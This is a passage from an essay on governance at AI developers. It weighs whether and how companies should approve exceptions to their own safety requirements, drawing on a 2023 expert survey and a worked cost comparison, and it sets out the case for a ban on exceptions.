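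If a developer loosens its policy shortly before launching a model, the change should count as an exception for that model. But a busy developer is nearly always about to launch something. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The cut-off should therefore be the start of a model's final tests instead of a calendar date, and it should apply only to changes that loosen a requirement. People will still disagree about whether some changes do, especially when the company replaces one test with another. The higher level should settle those cases, because the team launching the model will nearly always describe its new test as an improvement.

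Finally, the company should log every approval and eventually disclose it. Employees who expect an entry to appear in a lawsuit may let lawyers write it, and the directors will then learn little from it. The company could keep a full internal record and, once the safeguard is in place, publish a shorter one that lists the requirement, the approver, the dates and whether anything went wrong. The published record would omit much of the reasoning, but outsiders could at least see whether an approver had never refused a request.

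### What experts agreed on in 2023

Parts of such a scheme had support before any AI company had published a safety framework. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, about half from AI companies, and rated up to 50 statements.

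Of the respondents who answered, 84% agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models. Support was similar for a committee of directors to oversee risk (81%), a chief risk officer (79%) and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board (86%), while 92% supported pausing the development of a model with dangerous capabilities. One respondent suggested that no single person or group should be able to deploy a system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful.

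These results support a tiered scheme less strongly than they appear to. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Two engineers on the same team would satisfy the statement about two decision-makers. Respondents did not have to choose between a safer decision and a faster one, or say whether a chief executive should be able to overrule the risk officer. Only 37 or 38 people rated each of the statements about two decision-makers, the directors' committee, and the risk officer.

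In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that the leading companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. OpenAI has since created its Safety and Security Committee. When Stelling and colleagues graded developers' frameworks in 2025, one developer scored 90% for its risk committee of senior managers and 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but zero for naming a person responsible for each risk. A tiered scheme needs to name these people, because without them nobody will notice when an exception to a risk's safeguards expires.

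### The case for allowing no exceptions

Some people would reject the whole scheme because it lets someone approve what the company promised not to do. A respondent to the 2023 survey suggested that companies set "red lines" in advance. Similarly, the *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* of Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, states that no activity is so urgent or important that the laboratory may compromise its safety standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also summarised the company's commitment in nearly absolute terms.

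The best argument for allowing no exceptions is that the product team may put its effort into finishing the tests if there is nobody it can keep pressing to waive them. Outsiders can also check whether a developer followed an absolute rule more easily than they can check a judgement that a substitute for the tests was good enough.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related argument against letting companies deploy models whenever outside auditors accept their safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under strong pressure to continue, he argues, auditors would rely on "unprincipled judgements", and companies would carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. OpenAI, which treats safety cases as a goal, acknowledges that it is hard to make them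 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Westover's criticism applies more strongly to exceptions than to ordinary launches, because a safeguard is already missing.

A ban also does better under the invented figures than one might expect. The formula compares two approvers and leaves out the option of refusing every request. Refusing would cost 0.9 × $20 million, or $18 million, for the training run, because nine requests in ten are safe. Waiting six days for the full board would cost $30 million in idle computers alone, so refusing at once would be cheaper however small the possible harm. The one-day committee would be best only if the possible harm was between $340 million and $515 million. Below that range the executive should decide, and above it the company should refuse.

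The Thursday request would fall in the range for refusal. In an earlier example, the launch had an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If there is a 10% chance that the exception is unsafe, the expected harm when it is unsafe is $1 billion. If refusing loses $20 million, a ban would be better than asking a committee, even one that answered by Wednesday.

These results depend on how much the company loses by refusing. If refusing a safe exception cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the one-day committee would be best for harms between $1.15 billion and $7.4 billion. Someone has to judge requests when approving or refusing could each do serious harm, for example when delaying a security tool would leave hospitals open to attack.

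A ban on exceptions also fails when the rule itself is wrong. In 2024, a strict reading of Anthropic's three-month deadline would have produced worse tests. Even if a company grants no waivers, its staff can reinterpret or amend a requirement. Anthropic ended its near-absolute promise by amending it. People who want no exceptions could reasonably answer that this happened because the company had allowed itself to make amendments.

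Their position is most convincing for a few clear requirements whose breach would be irreversible. For example, the Thursday company could ban publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities until outside testers have finished testing it. Outsiders would notice a breach immediately, and the rule would rarely stop anything useful, because the company could still offer the model on its own servers. The directors could still delete the rule, so the company would also have to promise long notice, perhaps a year, before a deletion took effect.
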